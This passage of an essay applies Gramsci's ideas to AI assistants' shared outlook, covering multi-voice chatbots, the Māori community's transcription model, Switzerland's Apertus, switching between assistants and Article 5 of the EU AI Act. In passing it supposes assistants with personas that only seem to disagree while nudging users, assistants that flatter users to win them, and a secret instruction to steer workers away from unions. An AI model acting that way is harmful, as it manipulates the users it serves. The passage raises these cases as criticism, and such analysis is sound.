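The evidence for the proposal is indirect. In one study that Ghosh and colleagues cite, 94 university students used either an ordinary chatbot or one that answered with probing questions. The second group did better on research projects and measures of reflective thinking, but their chatbot had only one voice. Another study found that several AI agents shifted people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated people. Ghosh and colleagues describe those agents as having distinct stances in one place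 and as a homogeneous group in another. If the agents all agreed, the study is evidence that groups of chatbots pose a risk and does not support the case for variety.

A single model may also understate how much people disagree. When researchers asked models to simulate the positions of 277 professional philosophers, the models produced agreement where the real philosophers were divided. Training on raters' preferences seems to make this problem worse. Ghosh and colleagues cite a comparison in which the entropy of models' answers, a measure of how varied they were, fell by about half after this training. A technique called modular pluralism avoids the problem by having a main model draw on smaller ones, each trained on a different community's writing.

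Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a company could build voices that seem to disagree but nudge users towards one conclusion, which would be harder to spot than a single slanted answer. They also note that users might tire of the extra reading or learn to ignore the voice that always objects. Nobody yet knows how people behave after months with such an interface, because most tests of these systems have relied on automatic scores or expert ratings.

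### Models that communities build

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that has aired programs in the Māori language since 1990, has taken a different approach. It wanted to make its archive searchable, so it needed software to transcribe Māori speech. Zuckerman recounts how Keoni Mahelona, a technologist there, first visited gatherings of elders to explain how a transcription model works and ask for their agreement. In ten days, 2,500 people recorded 300 hours of speech, partly through a contest between canoe-racing teams. The resulting model transcribes with 92% accuracy, and a language-learning app now lets young speakers compare their pronunciation with their elders'.

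This is close to what Gramsci meant by building a rival outlook with its own institutions. The community decided what to record and for what purpose, whereas AI companies copied most of their training text without asking. But a transcription model, unlike an AI assistant, doesn't give people advice on subjects such as pay or marriage. Zuckerman thinks Te Hiku's collection is probably too small to train a large language model with current techniques.

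Switzerland's Apertus does work as a general language model. Swiss public research institutions released it in 2025 with open training data, so outsiders can study that data. Zuckerman reports that 40% of it is not in English, including text in Romansh and Swiss German. That is a large share by industry standards, but a text's language does not determine its values, as the Chinese models with American moral priorities show.

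Zuckerman hopes that carefully curated models will one day be in dialogue with ChatGPT and Claude, and notes that Gramsci wrote from prison to ask his mother for the words of Sardinian folk songs. But Gramsci also thought that people who knew only a dialect had a narrower view of the world, and he wanted them to master the national language too. A community model would also have to be good enough for people to use it. If young Māori speakers practise pronunciation with their community's model and take their problems to ChatGPT, the community will have preserved its language but will have little influence on the advice they receive.

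### Competition and switching

In principle, a user who dislikes an assistant's values can switch to another. Competition has produced variety on partisan questions, since Grok and GPT now favour opposite parties when researchers force them to choose. It has produced much less variety in what Gramsci called common sense. The 25 models *The Economist* examined mostly shared an outlook on family, religion and personal freedom, so a user could switch many times and still encounter it.

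Users can leave an assistant over its slant only if they notice it, and most people writing with slanted autocomplete did not notice. Competition can also reward flattery, since people tend to prefer assistants that agree with them.

Making it easier to switch assistants would help with a narrower problem. An assistant that has stored two years of a person's plans and preferences is hard to replace, even if a rival gives better advice. European data protection law lets people move data they have provided from one service to another, but this right generally does not cover what a company has inferred about them, which may be the most useful part. A right to switch also would not help a worker whose employer chooses the assistant.

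### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

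The article covers a technique's effects as well as its objective, so the company does not have to intend the harm, but unintended slant may still fall outside it. If an assistant doesn't mention colleagues because its training text left them out, nobody has purposefully used a manipulative technique. The omission is not obviously subliminal either, since the user can read every word of the answer. The article also concerns decisions, so if the user's views on pay change gradually, that might not count until the user acts on them.

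A secret instruction to steer workers away from unions would be a much better case, because it is deliberate, deceptive and meant to change what people do. Even then, a regulator would have to show significant harm. One worker's loss, such as a pay rise she might have won with her colleagues, is fairly small and hard to prove, even though the total loss across a million workers could be large.

A narrow ban on deliberate deception is probably better than widening the article to cover any slanted answer that influences many people, even though the narrow ban wouldn't cover most of the influence on common sense. If the EU widened the article, regulators would have to decide which answers count as unslanted. That would give governments the kind of control over defaults that China's rules already provide.

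### Choice on the dominant group's terms

A Gramscian could support all these constraints and still distrust them. Gramsci used the term "passive revolution" for changes in which the side in power takes over part of its opponents' position, so that they never get to carry out the rest. He took the term from Vincenzo Cuoco, who had used it for the Naples revolution of 1799, which an educated minority carried out on French models without involving the mass of the people. Gramsci's main example was the unification of Italy. The kingdom of Piedmont, with its army and diplomats, provided the leadership that social groups elsewhere on the peninsula could not. As part of the same process, the Moderates absorbed their rivals, one at a time until about 1900 and then in whole groups. Italy became a modern state, but the peasants never got the land reform that might have brought them into politics.

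An AI company could absorb its critics in much the same way. It could answer complaints that its assistant has a single voice by adding four personas of the company's choosing, or invite the public to comment on rules it still writes itself. It could offer a Māori mode trained on a community's recordings and charge that community to use it. Each would give people something they wanted but leave them with less reason to build anything of their own. Ghosh and colleagues recognise part of this risk, warning that an interface with several voices may reproduce dominant assumptions about which views count as diverse.

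Liberals can reasonably reply that a choice is worth something to the person who makes it, regardless of who offers it or why. Employers who accepted a shorter working day may have hoped to prevent something worse for themselves, but their workers still went home earlier. If every reform counts as absorption, no reform could satisfy the critic, who would have to tell millions of contented users that they are mistaken about what they want.

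Gramsci's account of Piedmont allows a less sweeping objection. He thought unification was an achievement, but he called this kind of leadership by a state "dictatorship without hegemony" because the state did not try to combine its interests with those of other groups. On this view, a reform should let people change their options as well as choose among them. A right to move her stored memories to an assistant run by her own union would do that, while a fifth persona would not. Liberals could support this right too, since they have long defended freedom of association.

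A liberal and a Gramscian would probably still disagree if the union built its assistant and hardly anyone used it. The liberal would conclude that the workers had made their choice. The Gramscian would suspect that the workers had never seriously considered the alternative, and would want to know whether they still preferred ChatGPT after trying the union's assistant for a month.
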